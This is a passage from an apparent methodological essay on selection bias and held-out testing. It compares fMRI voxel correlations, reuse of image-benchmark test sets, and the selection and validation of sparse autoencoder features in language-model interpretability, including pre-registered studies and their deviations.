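Nichols and Poline (2009) also defended the field's methods in *Commentary on Vul et al.’s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*. According to Vul and colleagues, they held that the field's statistical practices were sound because methods for controlling false alarms across the whole brain already existed. But like Lieberman and colleagues, they conceded that the selected correlations were too high.

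Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, accepts that the correlations were grossly inflated but blames small samples combined with strict thresholds. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4 and a researcher tests it in 20 people at p < 0.005. Only correlations of at least 0.6 will be significant, and in his simulation the significant ones averaged 0.69. This inflation occurs even if the researcher chose the brain region using independent data, as Vul and colleagues recommend. Vul and colleagues accept the point and describe circular analysis as a version of the "file-drawer problem", in which researchers publish only their significant results. In a circular analysis, the unpublished results come from tens of thousands of voxels.

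Yarkoni's argument also applies to audits of features. A fresh audit set gives an unbiased estimate only if the researcher reports the result whether or not the feature passes. If 20 researchers each audit a feature on 40 new prompts and publish only if it passes, the published effects will again be too large on average.

Later evidence fits the view that many of the true correlations are small. *The functional neurobiology of negative affective traits* found evidence against any substantial link between neuroticism and several brain-wide patterns of activity that track emotional states. It used different measures from the studies of the 2000s, so it doesn't show how much circular analysis inflated their correlations.

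### Choosing a voxel and choosing an SAE unit

A researcher looking for a feature that responds to questions can correlate every unit in an SAE with whether each prompt is a question. This has the same form as a search through voxels, with prompts in place of people. The number of candidates is also comparable, since an SAE may have tens of thousands of units at one layer.

Selecting the best of many units can produce a high correlation by chance. Suppose that 16,000 units have normally distributed activations that are unrelated to the label and to each other. By a rough calculation, the highest correlation between any unit and the label would be almost 0.6 across 40 prompts and about 0.06 across 4,000. Real SAE units are inactive on most text, so the exact figures will differ, but 40 prompts are clearly too few both to search a whole dictionary and to measure how well the selected unit tracks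 the label.

A voxel gives a somewhat different reading each time the same person repeats a task, whereas a model normally produces the same activations each time it processes the same prompt. With a model, chance enters mainly through the selection of prompts. Vul and colleagues could tell that a correlation of 0.96 was suspicious because the measurements weren't reliable enough to support it. The same check doesn't work for a model's more repeatable activations, because a unit that sorts 95% of prompts correctly might really be that good.

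The researcher can also ablate an SAE unit, which the surveyed studies could not do with a voxel. But ablating a unit on the same prompts used to select it can give a biased effect size, as the simulated brain region with conditions A and B shows.

Fresh data are also much easier to get for a language model. Scanning another 18 people takes money and weeks of work, while a researcher can draw thousands of sentences from a text collection in minutes. Vul and colleagues recommended selecting voxels on half of the scanner runs and measuring them on the other half, partly because researchers could do this with the data they already had. For many language model features, a researcher can use a new dataset instead of dividing a small one. The exceptions are concepts that are rare in ordinary text or need carefully matched prompts.

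Interpretability research most resembles brain imaging when the researcher first chooses a unit from the whole dictionary. The later rounds of refinement are more like the tuning of image classifiers.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that became standard tests for image classifiers. By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same test images for almost ten years and often tuned their models directly on them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images to find out whether this reuse had inflated the scores.

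They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew images from the same larger collection, and two of them took the role of the students who had labelled the original set. For ImageNet, they took photographs that users had uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, and paid online workers to say which ones showed the right object. The new test sets contained 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then ran a wide range of models on the old and new sets.

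| Model | Test | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on the original CIFAR-10 set | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| An older method using random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| Best model on the original ImageNet set | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| AlexNet, an early neural network | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

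Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. With test sets of this size, sampling error explains only about one point in either direction. The two main remaining explanations were that researchers had adapted the models to the old test images or that the new images were harder.

Recht and colleagues separated the two by comparing models. Later models came after more years of tuning on the same images, so they should have fallen further if adaptation had caused the falls, but they fell less. On CIFAR-10, a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times its original accuracy, minus 72.7 points. A model with 90% on the old set would be expected to score about 79% on the new one, and a model with 95% about 88%. On ImageNet the multiplier was 1.11. The rankings stayed almost the same, although the best ImageNet model dropped from first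 to third place.

They also showed that the difficulty of the images could easily explain the fall. They built two more ImageNet sets from the same pool of photographs, using images that a larger share of the workers had judged to show the right object. Average approval was 73% in the main new set, and models scored 11.8 points lower on it than on the original. The fall was only 3.2 points on the set with 85% average approval, and accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the set with 93%. All three sets contained correctly labelled images. The original images had an average approval of 71%, so even closely matching approval hadn't made the main new set equally easy.

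If a researcher writes 40 new prompts and a feature's score falls, the new prompts may simply be harder. The best protection is to write or collect all the prompts together, then randomly assign some to refining the feature and the rest to testing it. If it is too late for that, the researcher can also run the first, unrefined version of the feature on the new prompts. If both versions' scores fall by a similar amount, harder prompts are the likelier cause. If only the refined version's score falls, the refinement probably overfitted the old prompts. With 40 prompts, though, sampling error could easily hide the difference.

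Recht and colleagues acknowledge that if adaptation had lowered every model's new score by about the same amount, the slope wouldn't show it. Ruling this out would take a second test set drawn at random from the same data as the first.

### Kaggle competitions and later evidence

Kaggle competitions come closer to such a test. Contestants see their scores on one hidden set throughout the competition, while a second hidden set decides the final ranking. The organisers usually take both sets from the same data, so a difference between the two scores is easier to attribute to overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used Kaggle competitions for a large study of test-set reuse. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), they found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though contestants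 had repeatedly checked their models against the first set.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* looks at a related problem, in which a program tries many settings for a learning algorithm and keeps the one with the best validation score. Overtuning occurs when the chosen settings do worse on new data than settings the program had already found. It occurred in about 40% of runs, and was more common with neural networks than with most other algorithms. The paper also cites theoretical work showing that reuse is less likely to cause overfitting when a task has many classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while a feature that sorts questions from statements has only two.

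### Whether reuse does little harm to a small feature study

These results support a serious objection to worrying about reused holdouts. Thousands of people tuned models on the same images for years without making the rankings unreliable, so a researcher who checks five versions of a feature on 40 prompts may seem to have little to worry about.

This doesn't follow, mainly because of the size of the test sets. The original CIFAR-10 test set contains 10,000 images, and the ImageNet one contains 50,000. If 20 classifiers all have a true accuracy of 75% and make independent mistakes, the best of them will score about 76% on average on 10,000 examples, but about 87% on 40. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes contestants exploiting changes in the second or third decimal place of a leaderboard score. With 40 prompts, correcting a single mistake raises the score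 by 2.5 percentage points.

The similarity of the candidates provides some protection in both cases. Mania and colleagues found that image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so one is less likely to score best by luck. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers also have relatively few kinds of model to choose from, because they normally evaluate a network only after training has given it high accuracy on a large training set. Two thresholds for the same SAE unit will also produce many of the same mistakes. But units from different layers may not, and a reworded label doesn't have to do well on a large training set before the researcher tries it on the 40 prompts.

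How much each check reveals is a less clear-cut difference. Kaggle contestants see only a score, but the labels for the CIFAR-10 test images and ImageNet validation images are public. Researchers could have studied every mistake on those images, and the rankings still held. Seeing the failures is therefore not enough to ruin a large test set. It is more dangerous with 40 prompts, because a researcher can remember each failure and find a change that fixes it.

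| | Brain-imaging correlations | Image classification | Feature study with 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | 18 people on average | 10,000 or 50,000 images | 40 prompts |
| Candidates | Tens or hundreds of thousands of voxels | Trained models with similar mistakes | Thousands of units, then a few versions of one |
| What the researcher sees | The correlation in every voxel | A score, and sometimes every mistake | Every failed prompt |
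| Can the researcher change the test? | Yes, by excluding people or regrouping them | No | Yes, by dropping prompts or narrowing the label |

On most of these points, a feature study with 40 prompts is closer to brain imaging than to image classification. It is closest when the researcher searches a whole dictionary of features and reports the top feature's effect on the same prompts she used for the search. If she chose the feature using other data and then compared only a few thresholds, the inflation should be much smaller, though still larger than on an image benchmark.

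The image results also don't fully support the objection, because they show only that a reused test set can still identify the better model. That's what most people want from a benchmark, but a feature study usually reports an effect size, and even in image classification the absolute scores didn't carry over. The best ImageNet model was still among the top three on the new images, but its accuracy was almost 11 points lower.

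## Sparse autoencoder features chosen on one split and tested on another

Researchers can remove selection bias from the reported figure by choosing an SAE unit on one part of the text and measuring it on another. Critics of brain-imaging studies recommended the same kind of split for voxels. A unit can still lack the effect its label suggests, even if it does well on fresh text. In an experiment on small language models, more than half the units with a strong link to a word failed a separate test of whether they helped the model predict that word.

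### An experiment on four Pythia layers

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines how often a causal test supports the label of an SAE unit. The researchers used two models from Pythia, a family of small open language models. They trained one SAE, with 6,144 or 8,192 units, on each of layers 4 and 8 of the 160-million-parameter model and layers 8 and 16 of the 410-million-parameter model. They divided 1,200 sequences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into 60% for training the SAEs, 20% for choosing a concept for each unit, and 20% for the ablation test.

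A concept in this experiment is a single next token, the word or word fragment that follows. A unit's enrichment for a token is how often the token comes next when the unit is active, divided by how often it comes next overall. If "of" comes next 3% of the time overall and 15% of the time when a unit is active, the enrichment is 5. Each unit's concept was its most enriched token, and the unit passed if that token's enrichment was above 4.

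They also checked that this threshold rejects null features, which represent no real concept. For each layer, they scored four: a random direction, the most enriched unit's direction with its coordinates shuffled, that unit's original direction with noise added, and the unit that was active least often. All 16 scored 1.2 or less and were rejected. The researchers acknowledge that this shows little. The noisy copies should have been the hardest to reject, but they came from units with scores of 137 to 187, so the noise had destroyed nearly all the enrichment. In an earlier run with a different definition of a concept, one noisy copy scored 69 and passed.

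Between 605 and 1,453 units in each layer passed the threshold. The researchers took the 150 most enriched from each layer and ablated them one at a time on the last part of the text. They measured the change in the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. If a unit helps the model predict "of", ablating it should raise the loss more where "of" comes next than it does elsewhere. The specificity score S expresses this difference in standard errors:

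S = (rise in loss on the concept − rise in loss elsewhere) / standard error of the difference

Ablation supports the label if the loss on the concept rises and S is above 1.96. Suppose the loss rises by 0.30 where "of" comes next and by 0.05 elsewhere, a difference of 0.25. If the standard error of that difference is 0.10, S is 2.5 and the unit passes, but if it is 0.20, S is 1.25 and the unit fails.

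Ablating any active unit might disturb the model, so the researchers matched each selected unit with three controls from the same layer. The controls were active about as often and as strongly as the selected unit but were associated with different concepts. The researchers tested these controls on the selected unit's concept.

Of the 600 selected units, 191 had concepts too rare in the last part of the text to test, and 4 had no suitable control. Ablation supported 45% of the remaining 405 (95% confidence interval 29% to 58%), compared with 0.5% of the controls. The share of units supported ranged from 24% in layer 4 of the smaller model to 58% in layer 16 of the larger one. The researchers had chosen the concepts using other text, so picking the best token for each unit doesn't inflate these figures.

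The other 55% may include units with correct labels, because the test can miss real effects. To estimate how often, the researchers calculated directions that should affect each concept, using the gradient of the concept's score, which shows how the score responds to small changes in the activations. The test detected 90% of these directions in the smaller model. In the larger model, this check often failed. At layer 8, ablating the calculated direction harmed the concept less than it harmed other predictions in 93% of cases. In the smaller model alone, ablation supported 40% of the units.

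The researchers also tried activating each unit where it was normally silent. Of the 405 units, 65% passed this test and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The activation test had no matched controls, though, so some units may have passed because activating them disturbed the model in general.

The three parts of the text were contiguous blocks of WikiText-2 and contained different articles. For 118 of the 191 excluded units, the concept was the fragment "send" in the name "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the text for choosing concepts, all in one article, and never in the text for the ablation test. If the researchers had shuffled the sequences before splitting them, they would probably have tested these units on the same article that suggested the label. Counting all the untestable units as unsupported lowers the overall share from 45% to 31%.

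### Changes made after the first result

The appendix describes several earlier versions of this experiment. The researchers first ranked units by how often they were active, and every top unit had "the" as its concept. They then ranked units by enrichment, but the top twelve had concepts that occurred only 3 to 29 times, which was too few for an ablation test.

The formula for enrichment explains this second result. Suppose a token occurs n times in N positions, and a unit is active at F positions that include all n. The token's frequency is n/F when the unit is active and n/N overall, so the enrichment is (n/F) / (n/N) = N/F. Because n cancels out, a unit that is active at 100 of 30,000 positions has an enrichment of 300 whether the token occurred 3 times or 29. The researchers therefore required each concept to occur at least 60 times in the text used to choose concepts. This change gave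 them little opportunity to fit the test to the results, because the units it removed had too few examples to pass or fail.

On 1 September 2026, before the first run with matched controls, the researchers recorded a specification. The main outcome was the difference between the share of selected units and the share of controls that passed the ablation test. The researchers committed to withdrawing their claim if the confidence interval for this difference included zero. The specification also fixed the score S and the rules for selecting units and controls. In the first run, 46% of selected units and 7% of controls passed. After seeing this result, the researchers made seven changes.

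| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Same text for choosing and testing a concept | Separate text |
| Concept | Token at the position where the unit is active | Next token |
| Ablation | Removes everything along the unit's direction | Removes only the unit's own contribution |
| Standard error | Calculated over tokens | Calculated over sequences |
| Controls | One per unit, matched on how often it is active | Three per unit, also matched on strength, with the majority deciding |
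| Confidence interval | Allows for variation between layers, concepts and sequences | Allows for variation between layers and concepts |
| Concepts too rare to test | Kept in the total | Left out |

Testing features on text that wasn't used to choose them removes a source of selection bias. Calculating the standard error over sequences rather than tokens is also an improvement, because tokens in the same sequence are not independent.

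The first result could more easily have influenced the new definitions of a concept and of ablation. Both definitions are reasonable, since a unit can affect only tokens the model has yet to predict, and erasing a whole direction also removes what other units contribute to it. But the researchers could have defined either term differently, and they chose these definitions after seeing how the first ones performed.

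The new rule for controls directly favours the main outcome. With only the first control for each unit, 2% of controls pass, about what chance would produce. Requiring a majority of three controls to pass lowers this to 0.5%. Leaving out rare concepts has a larger effect, but the specification already called for it. The specification also defined support by a bootstrap interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the data, but both runs used the cutoff of 1.96 instead.

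The researchers do not describe any new text for the second run, so the text for the ablation test may include sequences that contributed to the first result. If it does, that text is not a fresh audit set by the definition used here.

The conclusion that enriched units do better than controls holds despite these changes. The difference was 39 percentage points in the first run and 45 in the second, and it was positive in all four layers both times. The exact figure of 45% is less certain, but the researchers listed the changes, so readers can judge it for themselves.

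### Screening thousands of units

When a researcher screens a whole dictionary for units related to a label, such as positive sentiment, many unrelated units will pass by chance. Suppose that 400 of 32,768 units are related to sentiment, and that a test at the 5% level detects all of them. About 1,620 unrelated units will also pass, so about 80% of the units that pass will be false discoveries.

She could set a much stricter threshold for every unit, but would then miss many of the real ones. Statisticians often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this for SAE units using a method called Model-X knockoffs. A knockoff is a synthetic version of a unit's activations. It has the same pattern of correlations with the other units as the original,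 but the program that generates it never uses the labels. The method has five steps:

1. Generate a knockoff for every unit.
2. Train one classifier to predict the label from the original units and the knockoffs together.
3. For each unit, take the size of its weight in the classifier and subtract the size of its knockoff's weight. Call the result W.
4. For a threshold t, count the units with W at or below −t, add one, and divide by the number of units with W at or above t. Find the smallest t for which this ratio is no more than the target rate, such as 10%.
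5. Select the units with W at or above t.

If a unit adds no information about the label beyond what the other units provide, its weight is as likely to be smaller than its knockoff's as larger. The number of large negative values of W therefore estimates how many irrelevant units have large positive values. If 100 units have a W of 0.2 or more and 7 have a W of −0.2 or less, the estimated share of false discoveries is (7 + 1)/100, or 8%.

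Enkhbayar applied the method to layer 3 of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 units, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. This first step doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't favour units that match them by chance. With a target rate of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 units. At most 11 units scored −0.158 or less, because a twelfth would have pushed the ratio just above 10%.

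Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 units carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the knockoff method limits false discoveries but isn't guaranteed to find every relevant unit. It can easily miss a unit that mostly duplicates another.

The 10% limit is also an average over repeated experiments, so the share of false discoveries among these 129 units could be higher. It assumes that the knockoffs have the same distribution as real activations, but Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for units that are exactly zero on many sentences. The classifier's reported accuracy of 77.4% doesn't rule out a higher share of false discoveries, because it was measured on the same sentences Enkhbayar used for training.

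Even with perfect knockoffs, the researcher would need fresh data to measure effect sizes, because selection inflates the weights of the units that pass. The method limits false discoveries in a single planned screen, but that guarantee fails if she changes the filter and repeats the screen until she likes the list.

### How much data to use for selection

Splitting the examples leaves fewer for selecting features and fewer for testing them, so the division matters. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested several ways of dividing a fixed number of examples. They studied how units respond when the same request appears in a different form, such as after an irrelevant sentence or inside a template. They used some variants of each prompt to select units whose activation changed strongly and in a consistent direction, then measured those units on the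 other variants.

Each kind of change had 15 variants, and the table shows four ways of dividing them. Reliability measures how well the results of repeated splits agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Overlap is the number of units that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either. For comparison, the table includes the average change over the whole dictionary, which involves no selection.

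| Variants for selection | Variants for evaluation | Reliability, selected units | Reliability, whole dictionary | Overlap between selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 0.773 | 0.861 | 0.393 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.802 | 0.798 | 0.539 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.714 | 0.695 | 0.527 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.681 | 0.617 | 0.654 |

The reliability of the whole-dictionary average fell steadily as more variants were used for selection, presumably because fewer were left to measure it on. The selected units were most reliable with 5 variants for selection and 10 for evaluation. Going from 3 to 5 selection variants seems to have improved the choice of units enough to outweigh the noisier measurement. With 10 selection variants the choice was even more consistent, but the remaining 5 were too few to measure the units well. The best split will differ between studies, depending on how hard it is to find the right units and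 how noisy the measurement is.

Mei and Ma also tested how much the kind of fresh example matters. They used five methods to make each kind of change and wrote three variants with each method. On new variants from the same five methods, the selected units changed in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random units from the same candidate pool. When they left one method out of the selection and tested the units on that method, the rate fell to 89% or 85%, depending on the selection rule.

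### What a clean split does not repair

A chance match will largely disappear on fresh examples, but a real correlation will persist, even if the unit means something other than its label or has no effect on the behaviour in question.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected units on 7,063 prompts and tested interventions on 1,755 others. They prove that activations and outputs on ordinary prompts don't in general determine the size or sign of an intervention's effect. Ordinary prompts show how the output varies across the activations they produce, but steering can push the activations in a direction in which none of them vary. Two networks could therefore behave identically on every ordinary prompt and respond to steering in opposite ways. In their test data, nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the directions in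 which the observed activations varied, partly because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven.

They illustrate the problem with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which the model Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the unit that ranked first on a measure of importance barely changed this probability, while ablating the unit that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after analysing the results, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

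Guo and colleagues' results across four models are better evidence. Predictions based on correlations had the right sign for 17% to 35% of ablations, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions based on gradients. The correlation rates are below half probably because that method often predicts no change. Sets of units selected by gradient also had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets selected by correlation. A researcher who wants to claim that a unit affects behaviour should therefore use interventions or gradients to choose the unit as well as to test it.

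Other studies of steering also find that activation scores are an imperfect guide to which units to steer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) kept the 300 units with the strongest activation contrast in each condition, then tested whether each had a minimum effect on the output. All 300 passed for one Llama model, but as few as 75 did in other conditions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that some partly random sets of units steered a model better than the set with the highest scores. This is weaker evidence, because those sets may have done better by chance.

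Some SAE units that appear to match a feature have no ablation effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) studied this with a small artificial network whose true features were known. The network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on it and found the unit whose direction best matched each feature. Researchers commonly count a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity of the two directions is at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. Bal calls a match causally inert if the unit is never active when the feature is present, so ablating it changes nothing.

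A well-trained SAE recovered all 22 features, but 2 of the matches were inert despite a similarity above 0.999. A deliberately degraded SAE recovered 18, of which 3 were inert. Bal writes in the abstract that up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 rule in a degraded SAE were inert, but that figure comes from an earlier run and refers to 17 of all 22 best matches, most of which had not passed the rule.

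The inert matches in the well-trained SAE arose because the network had stored pairs of features as opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned a single unit for each pair, and that unit could be active in only one direction, so it always responded to one feature and never to the other. Both features still counted as recovered because the similarity measure ignores sign. Some of these units could still be useful for steering, because pushing the unit in the reverse direction affected the second feature.

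Measuring similarity again on fresh data would not reveal an inert match, because similarity depends on the weights, not the text. Checking whether the unit is active, or ablating it, would reveal the problem. Bal also tested 83 concepts in GPT-2 small. Only 7 passed the similarity rule, and 1 of those was inert. Seven is too small a sample to estimate how common inert matches are in real models.

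A clean split also can't show that an SAE has found the directions the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which some components stayed at or near their random starting values. These scored about as well as normal SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting concepts from a few units (0.69 against 0.72) and on making targeted changes to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The remaining components still learned from data, so the units were not meaningless, but an SAE can clearly score well on these tests without learning its directions freely. Units from such an SAE would have been a much harder test of the enrichment threshold in the Pythia experiment than the null features the researchers used.

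### One feature before and after refinement

The most direct way to find out how much refinement inflates an effect would be to measure one refined feature on both the prompts used to refine it and fresh ones. A brief search found no published study that reports both figures, though one may exist. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has a suitable design. It chooses a unit and an activation cutoff on selection and confirmation data, then keeps both fixed for held-out texts. A study like this could provide the comparison by reporting the detection rate on both sets of data.

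The two runs of the Pythia experiment come closest to such a comparison. Ablation supported 46% of units when the researchers chose and tested concepts on the same text, and 45% when they used separate text. Seven things changed between the runs, so the one-point difference is not a clean measure of inflation from reusing text. The second figure would also be 31% if the untestable units counted as failures. Both figures are shares of units, so they don't show how much any single unit's effect shrank.

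*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* contains a cleaner comparison, from a physics experiment. The researchers fitted maps between pairs of simulated systems, including six control pairs in which they had broken the symmetry that the systems should share. A map passed if its error was below 0.05. On the data used to fit the maps, 5 of the 6 controls passed, with a median error of 0.046. On new data, only 2 passed, and the median error was 0.052. The error was only about 14% larger on new data, but the maps were so close to the threshold that this changed the result for half the controls.

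The same comparison would be easy to make for a feature. A researcher who saves every version can choose which one to report, then score them all on new prompts. In the invented example of the question feature, she would run all five versions on one new set and compare each result with that version's score on the original 40 prompts. She would have to test each version with its own threshold and label, and keep all the new prompts, including the awkward ones.

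## Two interpretability studies that fixed their tests in advance

The Pythia researchers recorded a specification, then made seven changes after they saw the first result. Two other studies from 2026 stayed closer to plans written before the results were known. One compares ways of grouping the parts of a network into mechanisms, and the other looks for a geometric signature of meaning in SAE features. In both, the main prediction failed, and some of the planned tests turned out to be impossible.

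### Which parts of a network belong together

An SAE breaks a model's activations into units. Parameter decomposition similarly breaks up the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) describes one such method, developed at the interpretability company Goodfire. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents, each of which responds to one direction in its input and adds to one direction in its output. A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance at each position in a text, from 0, where removing it should not change the model's output, to 1, where it is essential.

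One mechanism may consist of several subcomponents in different layers, so researchers need a way to group them. Braun and colleagues group subcomponents by coactivation, meaning how often they are important at the same positions. They say they didn't tune this step carefully, so a better measure of similarity might well exist.

In a 2026 study on Goodfire's website, *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested a candidate called Fisher cosine, which compares two subcomponents' effects on the model's output. Suppose one subcomponent raises the probability of a closing bracket in computer code and another does the same in emoticons. Fisher cosine would tend to group them because their effects are alike, while coactivation would keep them apart because they matter in different texts. Mayner identified this kind of case as Fisher cosine's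 weak spot in the pre-registration.

Mayner nevertheless predicted that Fisher cosine would recover the true groups better than coactivation, and at least as well as K-FAC, a measure that also uses the weights. The test used 20 published decompositions of small artificial networks whose true mechanisms are known. Fifteen came from the method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) and five from its successor, developed by Braun and colleagues. Mayner scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true groups and about 0 for one no better than chance.

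The plan also required the baseline, coactivation, to first reach an AUC of at least 0.60, because beating it would mean little if it didn't work on these networks at all. The AUC here is the probability that two subcomponents from the same mechanism get a higher similarity score than two from different mechanisms, and 0.5 is chance. If coactivation met this threshold and matched the true groups while Fisher cosine did not, Mayner would count the hypothesis as refuted.

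| Measure of similarity | AUC, published networks | Agreement with true groups, published networks | Agreement with true groups, planted benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| K-FAC | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Fisher cosine | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.36 |

Coactivation passed easily and recovered the true groups almost perfectly, while Fisher cosine did no better than chance. The difference in agreement was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.02), which refuted the hypothesis.

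The last column shows why the gate was useful. Mayner also ran the methods on 27 decompositions with planted groups, where Fisher cosine beat coactivation by 0.36. Coactivation's AUC there was only 0.47, below the gate, so Mayner reports the result as a diagnostic for an unusual setting and not as a win. Without the gate, someone hoping to save the hypothesis could have led with this result. A weak baseline can make a method look good even on fresh data, and setting the minimum in advance prevents a later argument about whether the baseline was good enough.

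The refutation doesn't depend much on other choices either. Mayner tested ten similarity measures and reported them all. Three were versions of coactivation, and the weakest of these still beat Fisher cosine by 0.77. Mayner gave each method the correct number of groups, but coactivation also won almost every comparison with other numbers of groups. Ten parts of the five newer decompositions were left out because they failed a quality check, but the result was the same for the fifteen older decompositions, which needed no exclusions.

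K-FAC's position depends much more on the choice of metric. Its AUC is almost as high as coactivation's, but its groups match the true ones poorly. An author who chose the metric after seeing both columns could have reported K-FAC as either nearly as good as coactivation or far worse. Fisher cosine does badly on both metrics.

### A split that the data did not allow

Mayner planned to finish with a real language model, the four-layer model with 67 million parameters that Braun and colleagues had decomposed. The plan required each document to stay within a single data split, as in the Pythia experiment.

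The text came from the Pile, a large collection used to train language models. The version used had already been shuffled and cut into sequences, with no record of which document each came from. Mayner could check that no two sequences were identical, but not that they came from different documents, so the original question remained unanswered.

Mayner then wrote a second protocol for an amended question and committed it before computing any test results. The protocol split 977 sequences into non-overlapping sets, with 195 for validation, 196 for a sealed test, and the other 586 presumably for forming the groups.

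The amendment changed the measures being compared as well as the split. Fisher cosine became a control, presumably because it had failed on the small networks. Coactivation would now be compared with K-FAC and a measure called tangent-field, which had done best on those networks after coactivation. Using the earlier results this way is legitimate because they came from different networks and did not involve the sealed sequences.

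Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a language model, so Mayner measured how well the groups compress it. The test keeps some groups, masks the rest and measures how much the model's next-token predictions differ from the full model's. Repeating this with different amounts of the model kept gives a curve, and the score is the area under it. A smaller area means the predictions changed less.

The number of groups was chosen using the validation sequences. Of six candidates, two were invalid under a rule in the protocol. Among the other four, 1,024 groups gave the smallest average area, 0.0080, and the largest was 0.0118. The average covered coactivation and both challengers, so the choice wasn't made to suit any one of them, although a challenger might have done better with a number chosen for it alone.

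Mayner then scored the 196 sealed sequences once for each of four random seeds. The areas for K-FAC and tangent-field were larger than coactivation's by 0.0109 and 0.0129, respectively, and both confidence intervals were narrow and far from zero. These gaps are large compared with the three methods' average area of 0.0080 on the validation sequences. If the gaps were similar there, coactivation's area must have been close to zero. Both challengers also did worse than a control that ignores the direction of the output effects and had an area only 0.0070 larger than coactivation's.

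Shared documents are unlikely to explain a result like this. All the methods used the same text, and if the shuffling was thorough, 977 sequences drawn from hundreds of gigabytes would rarely come from the same document. But the original plan required proof that the sequences came from different documents, which Mayner could not provide.

### No matched pairs and sixteen prompts

Two further tests were meant to support the compression result. The first compared how the parts of a group interact, and needed 256 exactly matched pairs for each comparison. The coactivation groups produced no exactly matched pairs with any of the four seeds.

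Too few pairs met the matching rule, so Mayner reports no figure for the comparison. Choosing a looser rule with the data already at hand would have brought back the freedom that the protocol was meant to remove. Mayner calls the comparison inconclusive, though the test was never run and that word usually describes an ambiguous result.

The second test used 60 prompts about closing brackets and 16 about possessive pronouns. One of the 16 was "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", with "her" as the target word. Ablating the groups selected under coactivation made "her" more than a million times less likely, while ablating K-FAC's groups made it about six times less likely. Mayner also switched off all the groups and restored only the selected ones. Coactivation's groups recovered 99.9% of the lost log-probability, and K-FAC's recovered 0.1%.

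The other pronoun prompts followed the same pattern. On average, the log-probability of the target fell by about 8 more with coactivation's groups than with either challenger's, and the widest interval ran from 5.6 to 11.0. Sixteen prompts are enough to show the direction of an effect this large, though they would be too few to measure a subtle one. The 60 bracket prompts may be less varied than one would expect from a set that size, because both examples Mayner prints begin with "The prose insertion is".

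The challengers did less damage to unrelated text, the third measure. Under the protocol's preset rule for combining the three measures, though, the results for both behaviours counted against switching from coactivation. Fixing the rule in advance prevented Mayner from choosing the most convenient measure. But coactivation may have won because its groups contain more of what the model needs for any text, in which case ablating them would harm the target word along with everything else. A fairer comparison would use ablations that do equal damage to unrelated text and measure which lowers the target word's probability more.

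### Curvature in Gemma

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, tested whether activation space is more curved along directions that carry meaning. Holonomy is the angle by which a pair of reference directions turns when carried around a small closed loop. It is zero on a flat surface and grows with the enclosed area on a curved one, so Richards divided the angle by the area.

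Any two directions define a plane in which to draw such a loop. Richards used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and compared three kinds of plane for each passage of text. An active-feature plane combines two SAE units that are strongly active on the passage. A mixed plane combines an active unit with an inactive one, and a random plane uses two random directions. Richards's main prediction was that active-feature planes would have more holonomy than mixed planes.

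The three kinds of plane also differ in how much of the model's activation lies within them, and this difference alone might affect holonomy. Richards therefore rescaled this amount to two common levels before drawing the loops. The study used 390 Wikipedia passages, which gives 2,340 measurements across the three kinds of plane and two levels.

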